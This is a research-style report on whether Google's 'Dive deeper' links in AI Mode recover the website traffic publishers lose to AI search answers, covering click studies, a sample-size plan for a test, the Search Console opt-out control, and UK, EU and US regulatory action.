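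One or two weeks is also a short time to change a habit. People in the hide group had been seeing overviews for a long time, and some may have kept glancing at the top of the page and leaving. They might have clicked more after a year without overviews. Many participants in the AI Mode groups were probably still learning where the links were, and with practice they might have clicked more often and rated AI Mode more highly.

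Google has changed its links since the researchers collected their data. Agarwal and Sen finished in February 2026, before Google introduced the Further Exploration list in May. Wang and colleagues published their results three months before the first reported sighting of Dive deeper. So neither experiment could measure how people respond to larger links with thumbnails at the end of an answer.

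## Whether more prominent links bring more visits

Nobody outside Google has published a test of Dive deeper. Studies of other links in AI answers give some idea of what to expect, and a rough calculation shows how often people would have to click Dive deeper links to make up for publishers' losses.

### The arguments on each side

An inline link gives readers little idea of what they will find. Dive deeper shows them a title, a picture and a description, which Keverenge says gives people a reason to click instead of "simply giving them somewhere to click". Readers who reach these links may also be more likely than most to click, because someone who is still scrolling after finishing an answer probably wants to read more.

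The links' position at the end of the answer also makes clicks less likely. Many people stop reading before the end, and Keverenge points out that those who have already found what they wanted may never see the links. People who do reach them have already read the answer, so only curiosity or doubt would lead them to click, whereas in ordinary search results people read a page's description before they know the answer.

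Seeing links to respectable articles below an AI answer might make readers trust the answer more and feel less need to open the articles. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) cites a large experiment in which reference links made people trust AI search results more, even when the links were wrong. That experiment is evidence about trust, so it doesn't show how links affect clicks on suggested reading.

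### Google's tests

Google has said that richer links did well in its tests. In August 2025, Google's Robby Stein said people were "more likely to click links that are embedded within AI Mode responses" when they had more context, PPC Land reported. Stein also called the pop-up previews of February 2026 "more engaging" in tests, according to The Verge's *Google's AI search results will make links more obvious*. Because those previews have descriptions and images, they are the closest precedent for how Dive deeper looks.

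Neither statement included a number. If a plain link gets one click per 1,000 answers and a link with more context gets two, people are twice as likely to click, but few publishers would notice the extra visits. The February design changed both the link icons and the previews, so a test of the whole design couldn't show how much the pictures helped.

Google almost certainly has the figures. Stein said in August that the company was training its model to learn where people are most likely to want to click out, which is hard to do without recording clicks. Nate Hake replied to Stein's post by asking why Google wouldn't share the figures. Companies seldom publish internal tests, so not sharing them doesn't prove that the results are bad.

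### How often people click links in AI answers

A Pew Research Center study, which Google has rejected as flawed, suggests that people rarely click the sources in AI Overviews. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked a cited source on about 1% of their visits to pages with an overview. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one, although the researchers counted leaving the browser for only five seconds as the end of a session.

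The 1% figure is probably too low. The researchers didn't see the pages that people saw in March, so they repeated the searches in April, saved up to three cited links from each overview, and checked whether the next page a person visited was one of them. This missed clicks on any links beyond those three and on links that had changed since March. About 18% of the 68,879 searches produced an overview, so the figure is probably based on fewer than 200 clicks. Agarwal and Sen's experiment a year later implies that people clicked links inside overviews at least 3 times per 100 searches.

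People may also use links differently in AI Mode. Anyone who wants a website can choose an ordinary search result below an AI Overview. AI Mode doesn't list ordinary results, so its own links should get most of the clicks that remain.

A small study of AI Mode itself also found few clicks. *What Our AI Mode User Behavior Study Reveals* (Indig and Johnson, 2025), published in the newsletter Growth Memo, reports on 37 Americans who each did seven tasks on a desktop computer while thinking aloud. Recordings of their screens yielded about 250 usable tasks. In 88% of them, people turned to the AI-written text first. The median number of outside clicks per task was zero, and 77.6% of tasks involved no outside visit.

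A median of zero means only that at least half of the tasks ended without a click. The same was true of ordinary searches in Agarwal and Sen's control group, where 60% ended without one. The 77.6% figure is more informative, and it is fairly close to the 70% in their AI Mode group.

The choice of tasks strongly affected the result. Two of the seven required participants to put a product in a shop's basket, and these produced 75 clicks, about two-thirds of the total. The other five must have produced fewer than 40 clicks between them, or about one for every five attempts. They included comparing two sleep trackers and deciding whether a language app is worth paying for, and an article could add something to the answer on both subjects. But the participants were working through somebody else's questions, and a person about to spend their own money might have read further.

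The study may also have missed some visits. The two shopping tasks made up about 70 of the 250 attempts, but only about 56 attempts included an outside visit. Either some people didn't follow the instructions or the researchers' count is incomplete.

People often leave AI Mode when they want to buy something. In a study reported by Search Engine Land, 69% of transactional searches in AI Mode led to a website visit. The article is reassuring for local businesses but says sites that depend on "how-to" traffic should worry. Dive deeper mainly suggests articles and analyses, so its clicks have to come from the kinds of search where people are least inclined to leave, including those that could lead to the retired gardener's page about weeds.

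### Descriptions, pictures and position

The best evidence for any part of the new design concerns descriptions. In *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, Liu (2026) mentions a 2019 Google experiment, previously cited by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, in which a display comparable to a listing without a snippet reduced traffic to news publishers by 45%. If adding a description exactly reversed that loss, 55 visits would become 100, an increase of about 82%.

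That is probably too optimistic for Dive deeper. The 2019 experiment used a results page without an AI-written answer, so people needed the descriptions to decide where to look. Some of the visits that news publishers lost may also have gone to other sites. If so, better descriptions partly move clicks between websites, and a section where every link has a good description would gain less.

The evidence on pictures is weaker and comes mostly from shopping. The Decoder reports that in an earlier Growth Memo study of AI Overviews, people preferred visual elements, star ratings and reviews when deciding what to buy. A photograph helps someone choose a bag, but the picture above an article about share prices may give the reader no useful information. A good preview can also replace a visit. In Indig and Johnson's study, people spent about nine seconds on product previews, and 45% of them went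 no further.

The main weakness of the Dive deeper section is that it comes after everything else. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, even with the AI Overview hidden, clicks fell from 23 per 100 searches on the first result to at most three on each result from fourth place down. Part of that drop reflects relevance, because Google tries to put the best page first. The Decoder gives scrolling figures for AI Overviews of 54% on phones and 29% on desktop computers, but these seem to describe how far people scrolled, so they don't measure how many reached the end.

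Aral and colleagues recommend a very different placement, in which every significant claim in an AI answer has its own link to the passage that supports it. They think this could increase traffic to publishers, but it is a proposal rather than a finding, and they say the question of lost traffic needs more causal research. Google seems to be planning something similar, since Stein called more inline links its "long term north star".

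### How many clicks would close the gap

The only available estimate of the gap in clicks per search comes from the part of Agarwal and Sen's experiment that they call exploratory. People in AI Mode made about 0.17 fewer outside clicks per search than people using ordinary Google. Four quantities determine how much of this Dive deeper could recover:

- *a* is the share of AI Mode answers that have the section.
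- *v* is the share of users who scroll far enough to see it when it is there.
- *c* is the average number of clicks on the section per person who sees it.
- *d* is the share of those clicks that the section takes from other links in the answer.

The number of extra clicks per search is then:

extra clicks = *a* × *v* × *c* × (1 − *d*)

None of the four values is public. The starting assumptions are that 60% of answers have the section, 40% of users who get such an answer see the section, 10% of those who see it click a link, and a fifth of those clicks would otherwise have gone to another link. Out of 1,000 searches, 600 would show the section and 240 users would see it. They would make 24 clicks, about 5 of which would have gone to other links anyway. The web as a whole would gain about 19 visits, or 0.019 per search, which is 11% of the gap.

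If the other three values stayed the same, *c* would have to be 0.17 ÷ (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.89, to close the whole gap. That is nearly nine clicks for every ten people who see the section, far more than any link in these studies received. Even if every answer had the section, every user saw it, and it took no clicks from other links, *c* would have to be 0.17, or about one click for every six people.

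The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | *a* | *v* | *c* | *d* | Extra clicks per search | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.003 | 2% |
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.019 | 11% |
| Generous | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.097 | 57% |

The value of *c* matters most, because it is the hardest to guess. Cyrus Shepard's opt-out test, which covered one site, put the click-through rate at about 0.9% of AI impressions. At that rate, a section with three links would get fewer than 3 clicks per 100 showings. The starting assumptions are slightly more favourable to Google. They give 4 clicks, since 40 of 100 users see the section and a tenth of them click.

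The calculation may also underestimate clicks, because Agarwal and Sen counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, while Dive deeper can appear after each answer. In a conversation with three answers, the section could bring up to three times as many clicks, closing about a third of the gap. The true gain would probably be smaller, because someone who ignored the section twice may well ignore it again.

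The gain also looks larger when measured by the share of searches with an outside click. If each of the 19 extra clicks came from a search that would otherwise have had no outside click, that share would rise by 1.9 percentage points. That would be about a fifth of the 10-point drop in Agarwal and Sen's AI Mode group, but only a tenth of the drop in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

Each of these visits may be worth more than an ordinary one. PPC Land cites research by the marketing agency Brainlabs in which visitors from AI search had 4.4 times the conversion value of visitors from traditional search. At that ratio, 0.019 extra visits would be worth as much as 0.084 ordinary ones, or half the gap. But conversion value measures sales and sign-ups, so it is a poor guide for a site funded by advertising.

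The clicks that *d* subtracts from the total still go to some site, so a single site can gain many visits from Dive deeper links while publishers as a group gain almost none.

### A test of the section

A randomised test could replace these four guesses with a single measurement. One group would use AI Mode as it is, the other would see the same answers without Dive deeper, and the researchers would compare how many searches in each group led to an outside website. They should count all outside clicks, not just those in the Dive deeper section, because clicks that merely moved there from inline links would otherwise look like a gain.

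Google could do this most easily, and a news publisher has already run a similar test. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses a 2024 experiment with the search tool on The Washington Post's own site. The newspaper assigned readers to groups by browser cookie. Of the 37,561 readers in the analysis, 10,922 saw an AI answer with links to up to five articles above the usual results, and the rest saw only the results. The proportion who got the AI answer varied from day to day, so the results depend on the assumption that readers who joined on the same day were comparable. A test of Dive deeper should assign half of users to each group throughout.

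Outside researchers could hide the section with a browser extension, as Agarwal and Sen did with overviews. Their main difficulty would be collecting enough AI Mode searches. SparkToro found that AI Mode had 0.34% of Google searches in early 2026. At that rate, an average participant in Agarwal and Sen's study would use it about once every six weeks. The researchers could recruit people who already use AI Mode often, or send everyone's searches there. Agarwal and Sen took the second approach and recorded about 42 conversations per person, but many people dropped out. In the new test, both groups would use AI Mode, so they should drop out at about the same rate, but the people who stayed would still be unusually tolerant of it.

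The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect:

1. **Starting rate.** In Agarwal and Sen's AI Mode group, 30% of searches led to an outside click. This was before Dive deeper existed, so it is a reasonable guess for the group without the section.
2. **Smallest effect of interest.** The starting assumptions give a gain of about 2 percentage points, so the test should be able to distinguish 30% from 32%.
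3. **Number of searches.** A common rule for each group is 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*δ*², where *p* is the average of the two rates and *δ* is the difference between them. Here it gives 16 × 0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 0.02², or about 8,600 searches. The 16 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none.
4. **Number of people.** Searches by the same person resemble one another, because some people click often and others hardly ever. Twenty searches by one person therefore contain less information than one search each by twenty people. To correct for this, multiply by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of searches per person and *r* is the correlation between them. With 20 searches each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. Each group then needs about 24,800 searches, or about 1,240 people.

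The total of about 2,480 people is more than twice the size of Agarwal and Sen's study. Doubling the searches per person from 20 to 40 would help only a little, because every group would still need about 1,050 people.

The correlation of 0.1 may also be too low. The differences between people in Chapekis and colleagues' data imply a value nearer 0.2 for clicks on ordinary results. That would raise the required sample to about 2,050 people per group, so a small pilot study should measure the correlation first.

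Outside researchers could test fewer searches if the extension recorded when Google supplies the section, even when the extension hides it, because they could then leave out answers that never had one. If 60% of answers have the section, a 2-point effect on all searches is a 3.3-point effect on those answers. Before the correction for repeated searches, the test would then need about 5,200 searches per group instead of 8,600.

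A third group could see the same links as a plain list, without pictures or descriptions, like the earlier Further Exploration list. Comparing this group with the first would measure the effect of the new look, and comparing it with the second would measure the effect of having links there. The test should also run for more than a week or two, because people may click on a new design at first just because it is new.

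### How to read the result

With 1,240 people in each group, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 1.4 percentage points. If the share of searches that led to a click were 2 points higher in the group with Dive deeper, the true effect would probably be between 0.6 and 3.4 points. That would support Google's case, because people would be making visits they otherwise wouldn't have made. The case would be stronger if the extra visitors stayed as long as others and didn't go straight back to Google. That comparison would also be a fair check on the claim in Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*.

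A difference of 0.2 points would count against Google, since the margin of error would rule out a gain of 2 points. If many people had still clicked on the section, it would mostly have taken those clicks from other links. A difference of 1 point would be inconclusive, because the true effect could be anything from slightly below zero to more than 2 points. The researchers would need about four times as many people to detect an effect of 1 point reliably.

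Google might argue that the section helps even people who don't click, for example by showing them what else there is to read. Researchers could check this with a survey or with a measure of search success like the one in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, which is trained on search sessions that people have reviewed in full. A good score without extra clicks would show that the section benefits users but not publishers.

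A much smaller test could check whether Dive deeper recovers all the outside clicks lost to AI Mode, which would mean raising the share of searches with such a click from 30% back to 40%. By the same rule, detecting a change that large would take about 53 people in each group.

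## Opting out, and what regulators ask of Google

Publishers who think Google's AI answers take away more visits than their links bring can remove their sites from those answers with the Search generative AI control, a setting in Search Console. The setting doesn't remove a site from ordinary results. Most sites would probably lose visits by opting out, and very few seem to have done so. Competition authorities are still deciding whether a right to opt out is enough.

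### What the control removes

Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced the opt-out control on 3 June 2026, the day Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered the company to offer one. Google began applying it for some British site owners on 17 June and opened it to websites worldwide on 31 August. *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (Southern, 2026) describes the regulator and Google's product team as working on the same problem at the same time, so it's hard to tell what Google would have built without the order.

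When a site opts out, Google stops linking to it and stops using its pages to write answers in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews in Discover. The site also loses its Dive deeper links, because they are part of AI Mode. It stays in ordinary search results and in the Discover feed, as 9to5Google explains, and the setting doesn't cover the separate Gemini app.

According to Google's help page, the control leaves several other things unchanged. AI answers can still contain similar material from other sources, so a gardener who opts out may see the same weed advice with a rival's link beside it. Google can still use the site's pages to help its systems understand language and to train AI models. To prevent the training, the owner has to block Google-Extended, a separate control in robots.txt. Blocking it doesn't remove the site from AI answers.

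Google says the exclusion generally takes one or two days, and longer for some pages because of stored copies.

News sites have more to lose by opting out than most sites. In July, Google was putting Top Stories carousels inside AI Overviews, which makes opting out riskier, according to Southern (2026) in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Top Stories Spot*. A newspaper that opts out may lose its place in those carousels, although it should keep its Top Stories places in ordinary results.

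### Settings for different parts of a site

The control applies to a Search Console *property*, which can be a whole domain, a subdomain or a directory. Each property can be set to include, exclude, or follow its parent's setting. A property that follows its parent uses the setting of the closest parent set to include or exclude.

If the owner of example.com excludes the whole domain but sets the directory https://example.com/shop/ to "include", pages in that directory and its subdirectories can still appear in AI answers. The rest of the domain stays excluded, including blog.example.com unless it has its own setting.

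Site owners can easily exclude fewer pages than they intend. In Search Console, https://example.com/ and https://www.example.com/ are separate properties, and neither is the parent of the other. An owner who excludes only the first could leave the "www" pages in Google's AI answers. Changing the setting for the whole domain avoids this, because the domain property is the parent of both.

Large publishers have the opposite worry, that the people who run one section can override the company-wide choice. In October, Google updated its documentation to say that owners of the top-level domain will see a notification when this happens (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice*).

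### Whether leaving affects ordinary rankings

Google says it doesn't use the control as a ranking signal in the rest of Search. In Britain, the CMA also forbids Google to penalise publishers for opting out, for example by ranking their pages lower. The CMA added this rule partly because publishers might fear retaliation in other countries.

An indirect effect is harder to rule out. Agarwal and Sen suggest that appearing in overviews and ranking well might reinforce each other over time. For example, people who see a site in AI answers might later search for it by name or link to it. Shepard's site still ranked first or second for some searches a few days into its opt-out, but this effect could take months to show.

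### When leaving pays

Suppose a site gets 100,000 visits a month from Google, and 21% of them come from AI features, the share that Shepard estimated for one site. If the site opts out, it loses 21,000 visits and keeps 79,000. To make up the loss, its ordinary listings would have to bring in about 27% more visits.

To make up for the visits it loses by opting out, a site needs visits from its ordinary listings to rise by *s* ÷ (1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of its Google visits that come from AI features. A site with a share of 5% needs a rise of 5.3%. At 10% it needs 11%, and at 40% it needs 67%. Site owners can now work out their share from the click figures in Search Console.

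The calculation treats every visit as equally valuable. The ordinary listings would need to gain only 13% if a visit from an AI answer earned the example site half as much as an ordinary one, and 53% if it earned twice as much.

A 27% gain from opting out alone seems unlikely, because ordinary listings would have to replace every visitor lost from AI links. The AI answer stays at the top of the page with links to other sites. Some people will scroll down to the site's ordinary listing, but others will click a rival's link in the answer or nothing at all. In Shepard's test, ordinary listings did slightly worse while the site was opted out.

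Opting out is more likely to benefit a publisher when no other site has the same material. If a magazine has the only published test of a rare lawnmower, Google's AI answer gets worse without it, and readers who want the results have to open the magazine's page. The magazine could opt out only the directory that holds its tests.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

Suppose two gardening sites cover the same questions equally well, and Google has no other good source. Each gets 80 visits from its ordinary listings and 20 from links in AI answers. If one opts out of AI answers, Google bases them on the other, which then gets all 40 visits from AI links. If both opt out, Google has no AI answer to show, and each site gets 110 visits from its ordinary listings. The table uses these invented numbers to show one site's visits for each combination of choices.

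| | The other site stays | The other site leaves |
|---|---|---|
| This site stays | 100 | 120 |
| This site leaves | 80 | 110 |

This site gets more visits by staying, whatever the other site does: 100 rather than 80 if the other stays, and 120 rather than 110 if it leaves. The other site faces the same choice, so both stay and get 100 visits each, although each would get 110 if both left. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

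Agarwal and Sen's experiment gives a rough idea of how much traffic publishers would gain if they all opted out together. Hiding the overviews raised clicks to outside sites from 52 to 64 per 100 searches. Radsch reports that links inside overviews supplied about 7% of the clicks on searches that showed an overview, or roughly 1 of the 52. Clicks on ordinary listings would therefore rise from 51 to 64 per 100 searches, a gain of about 25%.

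For the site with 100,000 visits, a 25% gain would turn 79,000 ordinary visits into about 99,000, almost its original total. So a site that gets a fifth of its visits from AI links might gain nothing even if every site opted out, while a site that gets 2% would gain a lot. This assumes each site's ordinary listings gain the average amount. Sites that often appear beside overviews would probably gain more.

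A joint exit is also hard to organise. It has to include nearly every site that could answer the question. For a question about weedy lawns, that means forums, shops and government advice pages as well as gardeners' sites. A few newspapers that report on the same court would find it easier, but competitors who agree to withdraw together could breach competition law.

Agarwal and Sen warn that AI answers could become less useful if high-quality publishers withheld their work on a large scale.

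### Who has opted out

Only a site's owner can see the setting, so outsiders have to infer an opt-out from Google's results. In *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, Liu looked for sites that still ranked in the top ten but no longer had a link in the AI Overview on the same page. The study used archived American results pages for about 129,000 searches, with two pages per search from before 31 August and one from after.

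Liu focused on the roughly 22,000 sites that seemed most likely to leave because they already blocked Google-Extended or other companies' AI crawlers, and compared them with about 180,000 sites that blocked none.

Almost no sites opted out in the first week. A second dataset recorded each site's 50 most recent links in AI Overviews. Of the 14,871 AI-blocking sites with a full record, more than 99.5% were still getting new links a week after the opt-out setting became available.

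There was also no sign that many sites opted out later. By mid-November, the share of sites that ranked but never appeared in an overview hadn't risen among either large or small sites. Liu also followed the same sites on the same searches over time, limiting how much the largest sites could affect the average. After 31 August, the rate at which overviews linked to sites that block Google-Extended rose by 1.1 percentage points relative to the comparison sites, from a starting rate of about 43%. Part of this rise may continue an earlier trend, but opt-outs would have pushed the rate down.

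The method can detect a fairly small share of sites opting out. When Liu added sites ranked 11th to 20th, the estimated change was +0.3 points, with a margin of error from -0.14 to +0.73. If 3% of the Google-Extended blockers had opted out, and none of the comparison sites, the rate would have fallen by about 0.85 points, which is outside that range.

Without the limit on large sites, sites that block Google-Extended show a drop of 2.6 points, which comes from Amazon, Reddit and the medical archive PubMed Central. But Quora and eBay, which don't block Google-Extended, had similar drops in September, and most of the large sites had recovered by November. Google had probably changed how it chose its sources.

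Liu could follow 423 of the AI-blocking sites individually, and Reuters was the only one that Overviews stopped linking to entirely. Overviews linked to it on half of the results pages where it ranked in September, and on none of 108 in November. Its ordinary listings kept their snippets, which fits the new control better than the older tags. Reuters hasn't said whether it opted out, though one of its managers said in June that it would probably run a test.

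Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone and Variety, and the education company Chegg had both sued Google over AI Overviews, but even they still appeared in them about as often as before.

Blocking AI crawlers is an imperfect sign that a site wants to opt out of AI answers. Sites get little or nothing in return for training data, but a link in an AI answer brings them some visits. Also, nearly two-thirds of the sites that blocked Google-Extended used a ready-made list from the internet company Cloudflare, which takes one click to switch on. Liu therefore looked separately at about 3,000 publishers and news sites that had written the rule themselves, and detected no fall among them either. The study can easily miss a site that excluded only one directory or opted out for only a few weeks.

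Liu's data end on 19 November, before Google showed site owners their clicks from its AI features, so some owners may have been waiting for those figures before deciding whether to opt out.

Before the control existed, a site could keep its pages out of AI Overviews only by giving up search traffic. Economists call this a *tie*, where a firm offers something its partners can't do without only if they also accept a second deal. Liu's main inference is that the threat of losing search traffic wasn't what kept most sites in AI Overviews. If it had been holding many of them in against their will, they should have left once Google removed it, and they didn't.

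The tie could still harm publishers, because a publisher can ask to be paid for its work only if it can credibly threaten to withhold it, and under the tie that threat was not credible. The control makes the threat more credible for publishers that are hard to replace, and they might use it in negotiations without ever opting out. Sites may also have stayed because, as in the gardening example, a site achieves so little by opting out on its own.

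### Britain's requirements

Britain has gone furthest. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator set rules for the company's conduct. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated 3 June 2026, sets out a binding requirement on how Google treats publishers. Most of it came into force on 3 December 2026, so it is too early to judge whether Google complies. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages. The requirement runs until October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

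The duties on control, data and attribution cover AI answers shown to people in Britain, wherever the publisher is based, so an American magazine has the same rights there as a British one. The CMA chose this scope so that publishers who opt out don't lose traffic to foreign rivals who have no such option.

Google is not allowed to get around an opt-out by obtaining the same pages from another source, such as a company paid to copy them. Many publishers wanted this ban to include open-source datasets, some of which contain legally questionable material. The CMA refused because anyone can use those datasets.

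On 17 June the CMA imposed two further requirements on Google, on fair ranking and data portability, according to Steptoe's *The Tiger Awakes*.

### The European Commission's case

The European Commission opened case AT.40983 on 9 December 2025 over two main concerns, described in *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*. Google may have imposed unfair terms on publishers and YouTube creators, and it may have given itself privileged access to their work, which would put rival AI developers at a disadvantage. The Commission says creators can't upload videos to YouTube without letting Google use them, while YouTube's rules bar rivals from training AI models on them.

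The case was still open in late November 2026. EUbusiness reported that the Commission had promised to treat it as a priority, but Creatives Unite's *Commission to investigate Google's AI practices* notes that the case has no legal deadline. A fine could reach 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue.

The opt-out could decide the outcome. The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a questionnaire that the Commission sent to publishers in July. The Commission asked whether they would use the opt-out and what would influence their decision, with replies due by 28 August.

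Google can cite Liu's findings to argue that publishers now have a free choice and prefer to stay, while publishers can cite them to argue that the choice means little if a publisher that leaves on its own only loses clicks to a competitor. The number of opt-outs can't show which side is right, because few sites would leave under either explanation.

Five French publisher organisations added to the case on 29 October, when they complained to the Commission about AI Overviews and AI Mode, which Google had launched in France on 22 July. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the organisations' public statement contains no traffic figures and that they haven't published the complaint. They say Google gives them no "effective control", although French sites had been able to use the opt-out since 31 August.

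A French press association also wants Google to pay publishers for AI Overviews, and in August it asked France's competition authority to require this (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). The request followed a July ruling against Meta.

### Brazil, India and the American courts

In November, Radsch listed Brazil's and India's competition authorities among those examining how Google's AI search affects publishers. Brazil's inquiry concerns payment.

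American courts have so far given publishers no relief. In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in general search. His remedies, decided in September 2025, did not give publishers a way to keep their work out of Google's AI products. The court had heard from no publishers, and Mehta wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it." Radsch considers the experiments on AI Overviews, which appeared in 2026, to be the missing evidence, but too late for that case.

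Penske Media and Chegg sued Google separately in 2025, arguing that they couldn't refuse to supply content for AI Overviews without losing their place in Search. A federal district court dismissed both suits in 2026, and both companies have appealed. Press Gazette, a British trade publication that Liu cites, reported that Penske's suit failed because the company had made no formal agreement with Google.

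Publishers often describe their complaint as a broken bargain. DW quoted Tim Cowen, a lawyer who advises publisher groups in Europe, as saying that "Google has broken the bargain that underpins the internet." He meant that sites let Google index their pages in return for a chance of visitors. That understanding may be real, but sites never signed a contract. European and British regulators don't have to find a breach of contract, because their cases concern what a dominant company may do.

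### Attribution, choice, data and payment

Publishers want four things from Google, and more prominent links help with only some of them. The table compares their requests with the CMA's decisions.

| Remedy | What publishers asked for | What the CMA decided | What more prominent links could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Prominent credit for the pages behind an answer | Clear, accurate credit and a clear way to reach the page | Satisfy much of it, if they lead to the answer's sources |
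| Choice | Separate controls for pages, features and uses | Controls over training and grounding, with page-level control over grounding in Search | Nothing |
| Data | Figures for each AI feature and on the quality of visits | Combined figures for all AI features, plus referral data | Nothing |
| Payment | Fair terms for the use of their work | No rule yet | Reduce the loss, if they bring extra visits |

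**Attribution.** Many publishers wanted the CMA to require "prominent" credit or set a minimum standard. Google replied that it already has good reason to credit its sources, and that a strict rule could force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable links, which might bring publishers fewer clicks. The CMA left the design of the credits to Google. It also dropped its earlier idea of requiring credit for every source that makes a "significant contribution", because identifying those sources is technically difficult.

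Inline links fit the British rule well because they show which page supports which statement. The "Dive deeper" links fit it less well. They give users a clear way to reach the listed pages, but Google presents those pages as further reading. If the answer didn't use a listed page, even a large link to it doesn't credit a source of the answer.

Google argued that controls for individual pages would require constant, costly re-crawling and confuse users. The CMA saw no evidence of extra crawling and pointed out that Google already offers page-level controls for other purposes. Google later agreed that it could build the new controls in nine months.

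Several publishers asked to be able to leave AI Mode and stay in AI Overviews, or the reverse. Google said that the two increasingly work as one product, and the CMA decided against the option because it thought more settings would make the choice too complicated. A publisher therefore can't keep its Dive deeper links while leaving AI Overviews.

Many publishers also wanted separate controls for training and grounding. Google objected that this would allow free-riding outside Search, because publishers could keep the traffic from AI answers while refusing to help train the models that generate them. The CMA required controls over both uses but didn't require Google to separate them in the way publishers wanted. Google also doesn't have to remove material its models have already been trained on.

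Some publishers thought Google should have to ask before using their work in AI answers, rather than leave them to opt out. The CMA treated this as a copyright question, which the British government is working on separately.

Publishers asked for separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode because people use the two features differently. Google said separate figures would be volatile and hard to compare over time. The CMA accepted combined figures, so the data required under its rules won't show how many clicks Dive deeper brings.

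The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) says Google must provide referral data so that publishers can judge the quality of visits from AI features. Google argued that publishers could already do this with Search Console and their own analytics, but the CMA disagreed. If a label shows which visits came from an AI feature, a magazine can check for itself whether those readers subscribe more often than others.

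Some publishers told the CMA that leaving features as prominent as AI Overviews would hurt them too much, so an opt-out won't get them a fair price. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, and the consumer group Which? asked the regulator to speed up its work on fair terms. The CMA expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers' bargaining position and says it will bring forward further measures if needed. Google already pays about 100 invited publishers when their work contributes to an AI answer, according to trade press reports from September that Liu cites. Their names aren't public.

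If Dive deeper brought many extra visits, publishers would have less reason to seek compensation for lost traffic, but they could still argue that Google should pay for the material in the answer itself. When Google announced the control, it emphasised links and said that AI features make people more satisfied and lead them to search more often. The experiments don't support the claim about satisfaction.

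Agarwal and Sen favour much more prominent links and designs that keep the original pages easy to reach. They see a fee for each citation as a possible intermediate step, but money alone wouldn't replace the readers who might have subscribed or come back. Licensing could also leave publishers financially dependent on Google. It would probably favour large companies with the power to negotiate, and someone who writes a gardening blog is unlikely to get a contract.
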